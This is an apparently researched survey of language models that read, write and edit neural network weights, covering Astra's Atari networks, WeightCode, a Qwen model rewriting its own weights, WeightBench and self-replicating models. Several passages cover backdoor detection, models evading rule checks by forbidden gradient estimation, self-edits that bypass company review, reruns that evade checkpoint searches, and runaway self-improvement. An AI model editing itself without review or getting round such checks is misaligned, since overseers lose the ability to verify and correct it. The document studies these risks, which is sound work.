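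Astra wrote complete networks for miniature versions of three Atari games, using the rules and source code but without being able to test its work. Takehi and colleagues compared the scores with those of networks trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that learns from trial and error. On Breakout, Astra's network scored 517 and PPO scored 25 after 500 million training steps. After the same number of steps, PPO scored higher than Astra on the other two games, with 88.9 against 53.1 on Seaquest and 55.2 against 53.2 on Asterix.

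Astra also wrote a network of about 1.5 million weights that plays Go on a small board. Without any test games, this network beat two small PPO networks. After 50 batches of test games, a version of it beat a PPO network of the same size.

### The Alan Turing Institute's replication

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London spent three days checking the reading and writing experiments, but did not repeat the Qwen repair (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*). Three networks that Astra wrote scored 514, 550 and 307 on Breakout. Astra's Asterix networks averaged 66, better than in the MIT experiment, but its Seaquest networks reached only 26. The researchers suspect that the PPO networks were poorly tuned. Another group's PPO had reached 679 on Breakout, though perhaps under different conditions.

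Astra could have memorised a Breakout network from its training data. To rule this out, Goworek and colleagues invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either, but the networks Astra wrote for the new versions averaged 515.

The Breakout network in the MIT post uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights; the rest are zero. Its first layer calculates where the ball will land, and its second moves the paddle there. Another test suggested that one of Astra's Breakout networks was in effect a program that Astra had designed and then expressed as weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude, in separate sessions, to translate that network into Python. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

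Researchers had already done this by other means. Tracr, a 2023 tool, mechanically converts programs in a special language into transformer weights. According to *Mixed Signals* (2026), Claude set every weight of small transformers for ten algorithmic tasks. For instance, a transformer that repeats the previous word needs attention weights that give the preceding position the highest score and a matrix that copies the word there.

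The approach works less well when nobody knows a good program for the task. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82.0%, and a trained network of the same design reaches 96.7%.

Astra and Claude each named the right game from a network's weights in 12 out of 12 trials. After the researchers shuffled the weights, both did no better than chance. But much of the information is easy to see, because each input stands for a square on the board, and a simple heatmap of the first layer shows a person where the paddle or the maze is.

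Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games that the MIT experiments had not included. Astra described the layouts well but usually missed the rules. For a game in which the player hits moles as they pop out of holes, it found the nine holes and named the game, but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

Finally, the researchers tested whether Astra could spot a sabotaged language model from its weights alone, without running any code. They built small models of 190 million weights and trained some of them to produce gibberish in response to a keyword. Given a clean model and a sabotaged one, Astra picked the sabotaged one in all 10 trials when the examples that taught this behavior were part of the original training. When they were added in later fine-tuning, Astra was right in 7 of 10 trials, which is not clearly better than guessing.

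In another test, Astra had to choose between a harmless adapter for Qwen3.5-0.8B and one that made the model lie or run a scam. It chose correctly in 23 of 32 trials. When the malicious adapter took effect only after a trigger, Astra did no better than chance. It never identified the trigger or worked out what the sabotaged model would do in any of these tests.

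## Installing new skills, and models that rewrite themselves

Astra's repair of Qwen removed an obstacle to using abilities the model already had. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to add skills that a trained network lacked. In their system, Claude Opus 5.5 studies a network and writes a weight program, code that inspects a network and computes an edit to its weights. Also in November 2026, two weeks after the MIT post, another group reported that a language model had edited its own weights and become more accurate. That result raises the question of whether a model could keep improving itself this way.

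### What a weight program measures and writes

Let W be the host's weights and I the information about the new task, such as a rule, a few demonstrations or some labelled examples. A weight program p computes new weights

W′ = p(W, I)

and the weight edit is the difference W′ − W. The program can run the host on inputs and take statistics of its internal vectors, but the rules of the experiment forbid gradients. It can change at most 20% of the weights. Once the edit is in place, the host runs without Claude or the program.

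One of the programs helps an image classifier handle noisy images. The classifier is a small vision transformer with 3.7 million weights that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It cuts each image into patches and processes a vector for each patch, much as a language model does for each token. Its accuracy is 89.35% on clean images but 35.55% on images with heavy random noise. Claude received 64 noisy and 64 clean images with their correct labels.

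Claude's program adds noise to the clean images and measures how the noise shifts the patch vectors. It then looks for neurons that do almost nothing on clean images and takes two of them in each of three blocks. It adds their average output to the layer's bias, so that the host hardly misses them, and gives them new weights. Each pair of neurons becomes a gate:

g = f(k(d·z − t)) − f(k(d·z − t) − K)

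Here z is the internal vector, d the direction in which noise shifts it, t a threshold, k the steepness and K the gate's maximum. The function f is approximately the one that turns negative values into zero. With k = 1, t = 3 and K = 2:

- If d·z is 2, the gate gives f(−1) − f(−3) = 0.
- If d·z is 4, it gives f(1) − f(−1) = 1.
- If d·z is 8, it gives f(5) − f(3) = 2, and larger values of d·z also give 2.

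The gate therefore stays shut on vectors from clean images. When it opens, the two neurons subtract the average shift that noise causes.

This edit changed 3,846 weights, about 0.1% of the network, and raised accuracy by 32.68 points on noisy images and 0.11 points on clean ones. The earliest of the three gates opened on 99.5% of noisy patches and 0.5% of clean ones. When Li and colleagues removed all three gates, accuracy returned to its original level, and when they held the gates open, accuracy on clean images fell by 5.03 points. The choice of neurons mattered much less, since the same gate worked just as well in two neurons picked at random from the block.

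### Protecting what the host can already do

WeightCode uses a selection rule as well as gates that open only when needed. Claude can submit up to eight candidate edits, which are tested on 4,000 images of the new kind and 4,000 clean ones. An edit's score on each kind is the number of images it fixes minus the number it breaks. The rule rejects any edit with a net loss of more than 20 clean images, or 0.5%, and keeps the remaining edit with the highest combined score. For example, an edit that scores +800 on noisy images and −15 on clean ones beats one that scores +1,000 and −40, because the second exceeds the limit on clean losses. If every candidate exceeds that limit, the host stays unchanged.

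The rule protects only the skills it checks. Another program helped the vision transformer with low-contrast images and passed the check on clean ones, but it made the network worse on every set of noisy images. It reduced accuracy by at least a point on 12 of 25 sets of corrupted images, while fine-tuning for the same purpose did so on only two.

### A new verb and a new action

SCAN is an artificial test language in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on SCAN commands that included "jump" only on its own. The transformer then failed on every command that combined "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice". Claude received the rules of the language, 64 old commands and the one example of "jump".

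Its program changed 257 weights. It set the 128 entries of the initial vector for "jump" to the average of the vectors for "walk", "look" and "run", so the host processes "jump" like those verbs. It also wrote the 128 weights and one bias that determine the jump action's output score.

A toy version shows why both changes are necessary. Suppose the vectors for "walk", "look" and "run" are (3,0,0), (0,3,0) and (0,0,3), and each action's score is a different entry of the vector. The average of these vectors is (1,1,1), so each of the three old actions scores 1. If the jump action always scores 2, it beats them on the average vector, but when the command is "walk", the walk action scores 3 and beats it.

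In the real network, the new vector alone produced no correct combinations, and the new output weights alone produced 26.9% correct combinations. With both, accuracy on commands from the final test rose from 0.0% to 99.8%, and accuracy on the old commands did not change. Fine-tuning on the examples Claude had received barely helped. Fine-tuning on many commands generated from the rules reached 99.6% accuracy, but changed 152,718 weights.

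BabyAI is a simulated room in which an agent follows written instructions. The agent could go to a named object but never used its "pick up" action. Claude used eight demonstrations to write a program that copied the vectors for "go" and "to" into those for "pick" and "up". The program also turned inactive neurons into a detector that triggers the pickup when the agent faces the right object. The agent then succeeded in 98.4% of new episodes and still did its old task. Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1% without damaging the old task.

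Claude had already learned what "pick up" means from its training, so the BabyAI demonstrations were not its only source of knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's prior knowledge is one difference between the methods.

Both edits also depend on computations the host already had. The SCAN network could already process "twice", and the BabyAI agent could already find objects. When Claude added an entirely new operation to a network that transforms strings of symbols, the network performed it perfectly on short inputs. It scored only 5.95% when the task combined the new operation with an old one, whereas fine-tuning on examples generated from the same rule reached 100%.

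### The matched comparison on ImageNet

Li and colleagues made their most careful comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The host was ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million weights. Each method received 64 labelled images with noise or reduced contrast and up to 64 clean ones. Each had eight checks and used the selection rule described above.

The eight fine-tuning methods included training the whole network, training only its last layer and training low-rank adapters of two sizes. Each method was allowed eight settings. The table gives the net gain, which is the change in accuracy on corrupted images plus the change on clean ones, in percentage points. Claude wrote two programs for each corruption in separate sessions.

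| Corruption | Weight programs | Best of eight fine-tuning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10.47 and 17.62 | 8.67 |
| Reduced contrast | 8.84 and 14.26 | 3.38 |

All four programs therefore beat fine-tuning under these conditions, though the first noise program by less than two points. Because results differed widely between sessions, a single run is weak evidence of what the method usually achieves.

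The conditions suit weight programs because examples are scarce and the limit on losses on clean images is strict. With 2,000 images of each kind, fine-tuning the whole of ResNet-18 gained 20.53 and 30.60 points but lost 1.10 and 1.95 points on clean images, which exceeds the limit. When Li and colleagues allowed a loss of two points on clean images, fine-tuning overtook the weight program in two of four cases on smaller image tasks.

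Another test checked whether Claude had used the host's weights or only general knowledge about noisy images. For the vision transformer, Claude received the examples, the checks and the network's code, but no weights or outputs. The net gain fell from 31.75 to 10.78 points for noise and from 17.98 to 11.18 points for contrast. General knowledge alone therefore helped, but the programs worked better when Claude could examine the network.

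### Why a copied edit fails where the program works

Two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order. Suppose network A has two neurons, with average activities of 5 and 0.1, and a weight program replaces the less active one, neuron 2. Network B computes the same function, but its less active neuron is neuron 1. Copying A's edit into B would overwrite B's more active neuron, while running the program on B would find and replace neuron 1.

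Real networks differ in more than the order of their neurons, because training from a different random start can spread the same information across neurons differently. Li and colleagues tested ten programs on vision transformers they had trained from different starts. When rerun on five other networks, each program kept between 83% and 110% of its original gain on average. Copying the edits instead gave average changes of −1.42 to +0.01 points. Matching up similar neurons before copying made no difference for one noise edit and recovered only 4.17 points for a contrast edit.

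A rerun takes a few minutes and needs no language model, but it needs 64 labelled examples for each network. The noise program chose different blocks in one of the networks and set its thresholds from its measurements of each network. Because the same program leaves different numbers in each network, a defender who searched checkpoints for a known harmful edit could miss the edits made by a rerun.

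Copying does work between closely related models. Among copies of ResNet-18 fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights, the copied edits kept 96% and 87% of the gain from a rerun. Many public language models are fine-tuned versions of a shared original, so an edit might spread among them in the same way, but Li and colleagues did not test such models.

Programs can also build on earlier edits. After the noise edit, Claude wrote six programs to improve the edited vision transformer on low-contrast images. Each added between 5.23 and 14.50 points on those images and left the earlier gain almost unchanged. However, a contrast program that Claude had written for the original network took over two neurons of the noise gate because they were inactive on clean images. That broke the network's answers on 1,224 of 4,000 noisy images. Two edits that each help a network can therefore conflict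 if someone makes the second without accounting for the first.

### A language model that edits its own weights

In WeightCode, a large language model edits small networks. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit itself, using the version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights (27B). The researchers, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities, posted the paper on 16 November 2026. It has not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times' automated newsroom found no independent replication ten days later (*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026).

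In an earlier study, *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own fine-tuning data and chose training settings, but gradient descent still changed the weights. Fan and colleagues blocked gradients and training software, so the model had to write code that computed each new weight value.

A session began with the model's graded answers to 256 practice math problems. The model could then run Python code up to 200 times to read and change a copy of its weights. It could also run that copy up to 20 times, either to inspect its internal vectors or to compare answers with and without an edit. Each of these test runs could produce up to 128 answers. The edits affected only the test runs, so the model always planned its next step with its original weights.

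For their main experiment, Fan and colleagues reserved 300 practice problems that the model could not see. When the model proposed keeping an edit, the software tested the edit once on 256 of these problems and returned the result to the model. The model then submitted the edit or withdrew it.

The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions. In three of these, everything it tried had failed its own tests, and in the other two it gave up its edit after the check. The other three sessions produced these results on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The original model's accuracy was 57.2%.

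| Session | Submitted edit | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise a bias by 3.0 in seven layers | 57.8% | 0.5 |
| 2 | Reverse one direction in the output of layer 63 | 61.3% | 4.0 |
| 8 | Raise a bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 63.8% | 6.6 |

The gain in session 1 is small and could be due to chance. Session 2 used the same formula as Astra's repair of the smaller Qwen model, but with a = 5 instead of 6. The bias in session 8 belongs to layers that keep a running summary of the text, and according to the model, raising the bias makes older information fade faster.

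As in Astra's repair, much of the improvement seems to come from finishing more answers. The original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers, and the model from session 8 did so on 26.1%. That 7.5-point drop is about as large as the gain in accuracy.

### Repairing deliberate damage

Fan and colleagues also asked the model to repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with very large random numbers, and the copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged 27B model did the repair after being told only that some values were corrupt.

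It compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in any other matrix it examined. It then capped extreme weights in the damaged matrix and 19 others. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought accuracy to 55.0%, so capping the other 19 lowered it by 22 percentage points.

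The repair also worked on images, though the model had tested it only on text. The repaired copy averaged 70.2% on six image benchmarks, compared with 84.3% for the original. However, the fault was unusually easy to see in the weights, because the researchers had chosen stronger noise after finding that noise at 30% of the final strength hardly affected the model's accuracy.

### What went wrong with the smaller models

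Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 had the same tools, but each failed in a different way. The version with 2 billion weights made no edits. About 90% of its code runs produced errors, and it once described itself as having no weights it could change.

The version with 4 billion weights added random noise and made other guesses. It compared the original model with the edited one in 17 tests, and each time the original solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited one solved none. It kept adding changes until they covered 240 weight matrices and vectors, and removed them only at the end.

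The version with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show whether it still solved the ones it had been getting right. This session did not include the check on reserved problems, which would probably have exposed the damage.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models grow. The results fit that conclusion, but they include only one complete session for each smaller version, and all the versions come from one family. The 27B model also had more attempts. Its first session, under the same token limit as the smaller models, ended in a withdrawal. A second session with shorter answers, which allowed more tests, raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

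### Why the gains are not cumulative

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the model in session 8 did not have the edit from session 2 and was no better at editing than the model in session 1. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of "the model in use" only rises over the sessions, meaning that each submitted edit replaces the previous one, taking accuracy from 57.2% to 57.8%, then 61.3% and finally 63.8%.

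The three sessions are therefore separate attempts at the same task. Their results happened to come in rising order, one of six possible orders. If session 8 had come first and session 1 last, the model in use would have ended at 57.8%.

The gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points also can't simply be added to give 11.1 points and an accuracy of 68.3%. The edits from sessions 2 and 8 both reduce the number of unfinished answers, so they may fix some of the same ones. For example, if one edit fixes 40 answers and another fixes 66, including those same 40, using both fixes only 66. The edits could also interfere with each other, as the contrast program did with the noise gate.

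For gains to accumulate, the edited model would have to run the next session on its new weights and improve again. Fan and colleagues leave this for future work. Even then, runaway improvement would depend on the model getting better at editing weights, and a higher score in mathematics would not necessarily make it better at that.

### Weights as a genome

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, used much smaller models to study whether language models can reproduce and evolve over many generations, as organisms do. In the "weights as genome" experiment, offspring inherit their parent model's weights. The parent generates text that runs as a program, which copies the weights and introduces mutations. The mutated copy becomes the next generation, and selection favours the copies that do better.

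The attempts did not lead to sustained improvement. According to Hintze, a population "melts down, freezes, or adapts a little and stalls". The mutation rate is part of the problem. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so selection favours accurate copying. Hintze points out that a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its own mutation rate to zero, which leaves no variation for selection to act on.

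The models in this part of the study had from about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, so the largest was more than 20,000 times smaller than the 27B model. In his replication experiments, Hintze kept the models in a sandbox, where they had no network access and could write only to their own folders. He also tested reproduction by teaching, in which a language model with 0.6 billion weights trained its offspring on text the parent had written. The offspring acquired only part of the parent's knowledge, and he concludes that this method is still technically and economically infeasible for large models.

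### Runaway improvement and unreviewed changes

Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, is among those who fear that AI could improve itself faster than people can control. In the runaway version, each model makes a successor that is better at making successors. Fan and colleagues call self-rewriting a necessary step towards such recursive self-improvement.

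Their results do not show a runaway process. Most sessions produced no edit worth keeping, the best gain was 6.6 points, and no session built on another. Hintze's small models also stalled. But some of these limits come from how the experiments were set up. Fan and colleagues allowed only 20 test runs and a few hours per session, and they did not test the most capable models. In WeightCode, gains did build up over two rounds of edits to a small network, though a much stronger model wrote the programs. The evidence gives little reason to predict an imminent runaway, but it can't rule out larger gains from stronger models.

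A model that changes itself without review is a more immediate concern, because it does not require runaway self-improvement. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that ruined it. An operator would soon notice a model that answers nothing correctly, but a model that gets better at mathematics and worse at something else is harder to catch. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy and whether answers finished, which does not show, for instance, whether an edited model still refuses dangerous requests. The Rio Times points out that a self-edited model is no longer the version that passed a company's review.

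Fan and colleagues call for each new version a model makes of itself to be tested for safety as well as performance on the task, and for a person to confirm it before anyone uses it. They argue that review is feasible because each edit is code that people can read and undo.

Reading the code does help. In WeightCode, an automatic audit missed three exploratory sessions that had used a forbidden way of estimating gradients, and Li and colleagues found them by reading the programs. Fan and colleagues examined all 573 code runs from nine of their sessions, because nothing had blocked the models from opening other files on the computer. They found that no model had opened the original weights or the test problems.

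But a reviewer can understand an edit's code without knowing everything the edit changes. The edit from session 8, for example, amounts to adding 0.5 to one set of biases in 48 layers, and its other effects aren't clear from that instruction. Reviewers would therefore have to rely mainly on tests of the edited model when deciding whether to approve it.

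## How the method compares with fine-tuning and simple search

Astra's repair of Qwen raised the model's scores, but the scores don't show how Astra found the edit. It may have understood the weights well enough to work out which ones caused the loops. It may have searched by trying one change after another and keeping what helped. Or it may have recognised a familiar kind of network and applied a fix it remembered from training. If it only searched, a program that uses much less compute could do the same job. If it relied on recognition, it would fail on unfamiliar networks.

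An editor that searches has to run the network to test its edits, so it should fail when it can't, and a simple program given the same number of runs should do about as well. An editor that relies on recognizing a familiar network should fail when someone disguises that network without changing what it computes. An editor that understands the weights should succeed in both cases, and it should also be able to tell which edits are impossible.

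Testing an edit on new problems can rule out luck, but the edit may still have come from simple search or rely on a shortcut. Part of the gain from Claude's repair of the same Qwen model, for example, came from a change that acts like a higher sampling temperature. Fan and colleagues prevented this shortcut by rejecting edits that changed the output layer or the last normalisation step, or that only rescaled a whole matrix.

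### Reading weights when the labels move

Ahmed tested recognition on small image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights as plain text, rounded to three decimal places. It could not run code or the network, and the prompt did not name the dataset or the classes.

Ahmed had stopped training one network after three steps, and Claude inferred roughly that number from the network's running averages. These averages start at 1, and each training step retains 90% of the old value. After three steps, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains, which is visible in the stored numbers.

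Claude misnamed the classes when their order was changed. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In its standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude named CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence and correctly said that the last layer separates these two groups. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network computed the same scores in a different order, and its accuracy stayed at about 82%. Claude found the vehicle group in its new positions but named the outputs as if they were still in the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. For instance, it labelled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse.

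Someone who followed the computation from the pixels to the outputs would not need the standard order. Claude made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It correctly found a feature that responds to dark green and favours output 4, but concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when it meant trees.

Recognition does not explain everything. All the prompts described the input as colour images, yet Claude deduced from the weights that the networks for Japanese characters had been trained only on greyscale images, although it then mistook the characters for digits. Ahmed also ran the label test only once, with a question that invited the name of a well-known dataset. Tracing 125,000 weights by hand may be beyond any reader, and Ahmed did not test editing. Memory is a weaker explanation for the ability to write networks, because Astra also wrote working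 networks for the mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that Goworek and colleagues invented for their replication.

### Taking away the test runs

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) limits search directly. Its 42 tasks use networks with about 2,000 to 7 billion weights. In the reading tasks, a language model may analyse the weights with Python but may not run the network. Some other tasks allow a limited number of test runs.

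A model with Python could get around this rule by multiplying the weights together itself, so the software tracks the multiplications. It flags code that passes an input through one weight matrix, a non-linear function and a second matrix, because that amounts to running part of the network. In a trial with 29 scripted ways of cheating, it flagged 28, and the sandbox blocked the other.

The software also disguises the networks by reordering their neurons and rotating their internal vectors. Suppose one layer produces a vector h and the next multiplies it by W. The software can change the first layer's output to Rh, where R is a rotation, and replace W with WRᵀ. The result is WRᵀRh = Wh, because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The network computes the same thing with different stored numbers, so remembering the position of a known weight doesn't help.

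The score for a task is a product of four factors:

S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

G is the gain on the task, from 0 to 1, and D is the loss on tests of other abilities. The last two factors penalise the size of the edit, u, and the share of the compute budget used, c. An edit that achieves a gain of 0.6, lowers scores on the other tests by ten points, and reaches both its size limit and its compute budget scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.39. An edit that exceeds its size limit scores zero.

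The table gives the average scores of three of the five language models tested.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a network | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 | 0.187 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Writing a network | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.238 |

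Trial and error can't easily explain the high scores for reading and writing, since the models got them without running the networks. Familiarity with games such as Breakout may still have helped, because the disguise hides positions but not the kind of task.

Repair was much harder. GPT-6.1-sol's score covers only nine of the 13 repair tasks, excluding the four that involve reasoning loops. On the task of repairing a language model, no editor's fix worked nearly as well as one computed with gradients. The Claude models also did no better than guessing when they had to judge whether a skill was blocked, and so repairable, or had never been learned. This is a serious problem for the explanation that editors succeed because they understand the network.

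These scores are lower bounds because runs that the software flags count as zero until a person reviews them. Claude Opus's 77 runs included 11 flagged ones that nobody had yet reviewed. For half the tasks, the solution used to show that the task was possible relied on access that the editors did not have, such as access to gradients, so a low score on those tasks may mean that they could not be done under the rules.

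### Editing without a language model

Yao removed the language model. The crudest replacement is a search that changes all the weights at random. MeZO, a method from 2023, makes this search more efficient by shifting the weights slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and estimating the slope from the two losses. In the earlier example with a single weight w = 1 and a loss of (2w − 6)², trying 1.1 and 0.9 gives losses of 14.44 and 17.64. The estimated slope is (14.44 − 17.64)/0.2 = −16, the same as the true gradient. But with millions of weights, each trial measures the combined effect of changing all of them, so it reveals little about any one weight.

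Yao tried MeZO on the small Qwen model that Astra had repaired, with a limit of about 1,000 tokens per answer. The model's accuracy on 128 GSM8K problems fell from 14.1% to 10.9%. With a matched number of forward passes, Yao's procedure raised accuracy to 52.3%. Blind search is therefore a poor explanation for the successful repairs, and any search that works must have some guidance about where to look.

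Yao's procedure gets that guidance from fixed rules. It uses no gradients and has four stages:

1. **Measure.** The program divides the largest weight in each matrix by the median weight. It also runs the network on good and bad examples and records the averages and spreads of the internal vectors.
2. **Locate.** It looks for matrices with unusually large weights and for layers where the good and bad examples differ most.
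3. **Compute an edit.** It can cap extreme weights, remove an unwanted direction, rescale features whose spread has changed, or solve for new weights in the last layer.
4. **Check.** It tests the edited network and restores the original weights if the network fails, as described earlier.

For example, suppose the ratio in the first stage is about 5 for most matrices and 400 for one. That matrix scores 400/5 = 80, above the program's threshold of 4. If its median weight is 0.02 and the cap is ten times the median, the program reduces a weight of 8 to 0.2. In rescaling, if frost on the camera doubles a feature's spread, the program halves the weights applied to that feature.

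Yao compared the fixed procedure with language models that wrote their own repair code. In one test, random bit flips had reduced the accuracy of DINOv2, an image network with 86.6 million weights, from 97.5% to 16.5%. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least 80% of the lost accuracy. A 27-billion-weight Qwen model succeeded in three of five trials and took 116 seconds on average. The fixed procedure succeeded every time and took 0.93 seconds, although its average recovery of 80.2% was barely above the threshold. The Qwen model also had at most three turns, far fewer than in Fan and colleagues' sessions.

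Bad code was only part of the Qwen model's problem. In another test, the model had the same ready-made editing tools as the fixed procedure and had to choose the right ones for 18 hidden faults. It chose correctly in six cases, and the procedure did so in 15. Trying every tool also solved 15 but took about seven times as long as the procedure. Handling a known list of faults therefore requires neither understanding nor a language model.

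But Yao built his own understanding into the procedure. He knew about the reasoning loops and designed an edit for them, whereas Astra had to find out what was wrong. The 18 hidden faults also came from a short list, so the results don't show how the procedure would handle a fault that nobody had anticipated. Yao acknowledges that stronger language models, which he did not test, may still help there.

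The procedure has other limits:

- It can keep or reject only one edit at a time. When ResNet-18 had both damaged weights and badly corrupted images, the benefit of repairing the weights did not show up in the check unless the program had first adjusted the network to the images.
- It should have left a network with a backdoor unchanged, but edited it in all three trials.
- Removing a direction also removes anything useful that shares it.
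- The formula for the last layer can't use information that earlier layers have discarded.

Yao cites small random errors spread over every layer as a case where gradients do better than the last-layer formula. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters reached 70.3% accuracy in that case, and the formula reached 48.2%. However, the network scored 85.5% before either method was applied, so both made it worse.

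Gradient training can also supplement direct edits. On a version of DINOv2 with damaged weights and frosted images, training adapters in all 12 layers for 50 steps reached 15.3% accuracy. Yao's edits alone reached 85.3%. Adding one small adapter to the layer that the program had identified as damaged raised accuracy to 88.1%.

### What language models do when they edit

In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) scored more than 2,600 attempts by five language models to edit image classifiers. Some tasks required the language model to correct a mistake, such as a confusion between two classes, and others required it to move a concept, such as one species of bird, to a different class.

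The editor could measure the network's responses to five or eight images of the concept and to 64 images whose classification should stay the same. It had no access to the images themselves or to information about where the network came from. Each attempt allowed 20 test runs, 30 readings of weights and eight edits. The net score is the share of new target images that the edit fixes, minus the share of other images that it disturbs. An edit that fixes 70% and disturbs 5% scores 0.65.

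On ordinary networks, Astra scored 0.63 on average and Claude Opus 0.60. Both got most of their final score from their first edit and used later edits largely to reduce side effects. On one set of bird tasks, allowing Claude four, eight or 12 edits made no measurable difference. Little of their success therefore came from long trial and error with edits, though both models measured the network before changing it.

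Claude nearly always changed the last layer, using an edit that was close to rank-one and based on the difference between the average features of the target images and those of the others. In eight of nine settings, its edits had a similarity of 0.72 to 0.93 with the edits given by a standard formula of this kind, where 1 means the same direction. For these tasks, Claude took measurements, applied a simple formula and made a few corrections, which takes more knowledge than a blind search but does not require tracing the whole computation.

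### Training a network to be easier to edit

Ropinski and Kranz used this pattern to prepare networks for later edits. Their method, Edit-Ready Training, rehearses edits while the network is still learning. A simplified version of the rehearsed edit is

W′ = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

where d is the direction that distinguishes the concept. The vectors e_t and e_y select the rows of W that score the new class and the old one, and β sets the size of the edit.

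Suppose the average features are (2,1,3) for the concept and (2,1,0) for other images. They differ only in the third entry, so d = (0,0,1). If the old class has the row (2,0,0) and the new class has the row (0,2,0), the concept scores 4 for the old class and 2 for the new one. With β = 0.5, the rows become (2,0,−0.5) and (0,2,0.5), and the concept's scores become 2.5 and 3.5. The classifier now assigns the concept to the new class, while the scores for other images remain 4 and 2.

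At each training step, the software makes such an edit on a temporary copy of the last layer. It tests the edited network on new images of the concept and on images whose outputs should not change. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the original weights so that the edit would have worked better. Over time, this should give each concept a direction that an editor can change without disturbing much else.

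The training raised Astra's average from 0.63 to 0.74 and Claude's from 0.60 to 0.72. It helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit. For one network that classifies birds, Claude's score rose from 0.33 to 0.76, even though the training rehearsals had not included the species Claude had to move. In four of the nine settings, the training made little difference on average. An older method that rehearses gradient steps averaged 0.71 for Astra and 0.68 for Claude, not significantly worse than this training.

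Two weaker editors, GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, did not reliably benefit from the preparation. It can also reduce accuracy, since one prepared network was four to five points less accurate than the others before any edit. A network that is easier to repair in this way is also easier to attack, because moving a bird species to the wrong class is a form of sabotage.

### Weight edits and fine-tuning compared

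Weight edits can work with very few examples. Yao's last-layer formula stopped improving after 16 to 64 examples. WeightCode's ImageNet comparison showed that fine-tuning gains more from additional data. It is also the most closely matched comparison between a language model's edits and fine-tuning, because both methods had the same images, checks and selection rule.

Gradient-based fine-tuning is clearly better at teaching a model new information. Yao tried to teach an 8-billion-weight Qwen model about 16 invented names, then tested it with reworded questions. The model answered 43.8% correctly with adapter fine-tuning and none with the last-layer formula.

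Yao measures compute in units, counting a forward pass on one example as one unit and a training step on one example as three, because computing gradients takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. On DINOv2, the last-layer formula reached its best result with 256 units. Fine-tuning the last layer needed about 4,096 units, or 21 training steps on 64 images, to match that result. The formula took 0.07 seconds and 2.2 gigabytes of memory, while five steps of full fine-tuning took 0.99 seconds and 14.3 gigabytes. On the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the formula was slower, at 1.01 seconds against 0.81 for five steps of adapter training, and used only slightly less memory.

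These figures exclude the computation used by any language model that chooses the edit. In Yao's bit-flip test, the 27-billion-weight editor processed about 4,271 tokens per attempt. At roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, each attempt used as much computation as training DINOv2 on about 1,700 images. For a single small network, the editor can therefore use far more computation than the fine-tuning it replaces. This disadvantage shrinks if the editor writes a reusable program, as in WeightCode, or if the edited network is very large.

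**Damage to other skills.** Yao compared three ways of inserting 32 false facts into the same Qwen model. In the table, perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | New fact given | Related facts preserved | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao's last-layer formula | 87.5% | 90.6% | 5.04 |
| Edit in the style of ROME | 96.9% | 65.6% | 5.53 |
| Gradient training | 100% | 53.1% | 58.8 |

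Gradient training inserted every fact but did the most damage. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning that includes ordinary text to protect other skills. No language model chose these edits, but edits that language models choose can also do damage. In the tests by Ropinski and Kranz, Astra's and Claude's edits lowered overall accuracy by three to four points, and Gemma's lowered it by 10 to 18.

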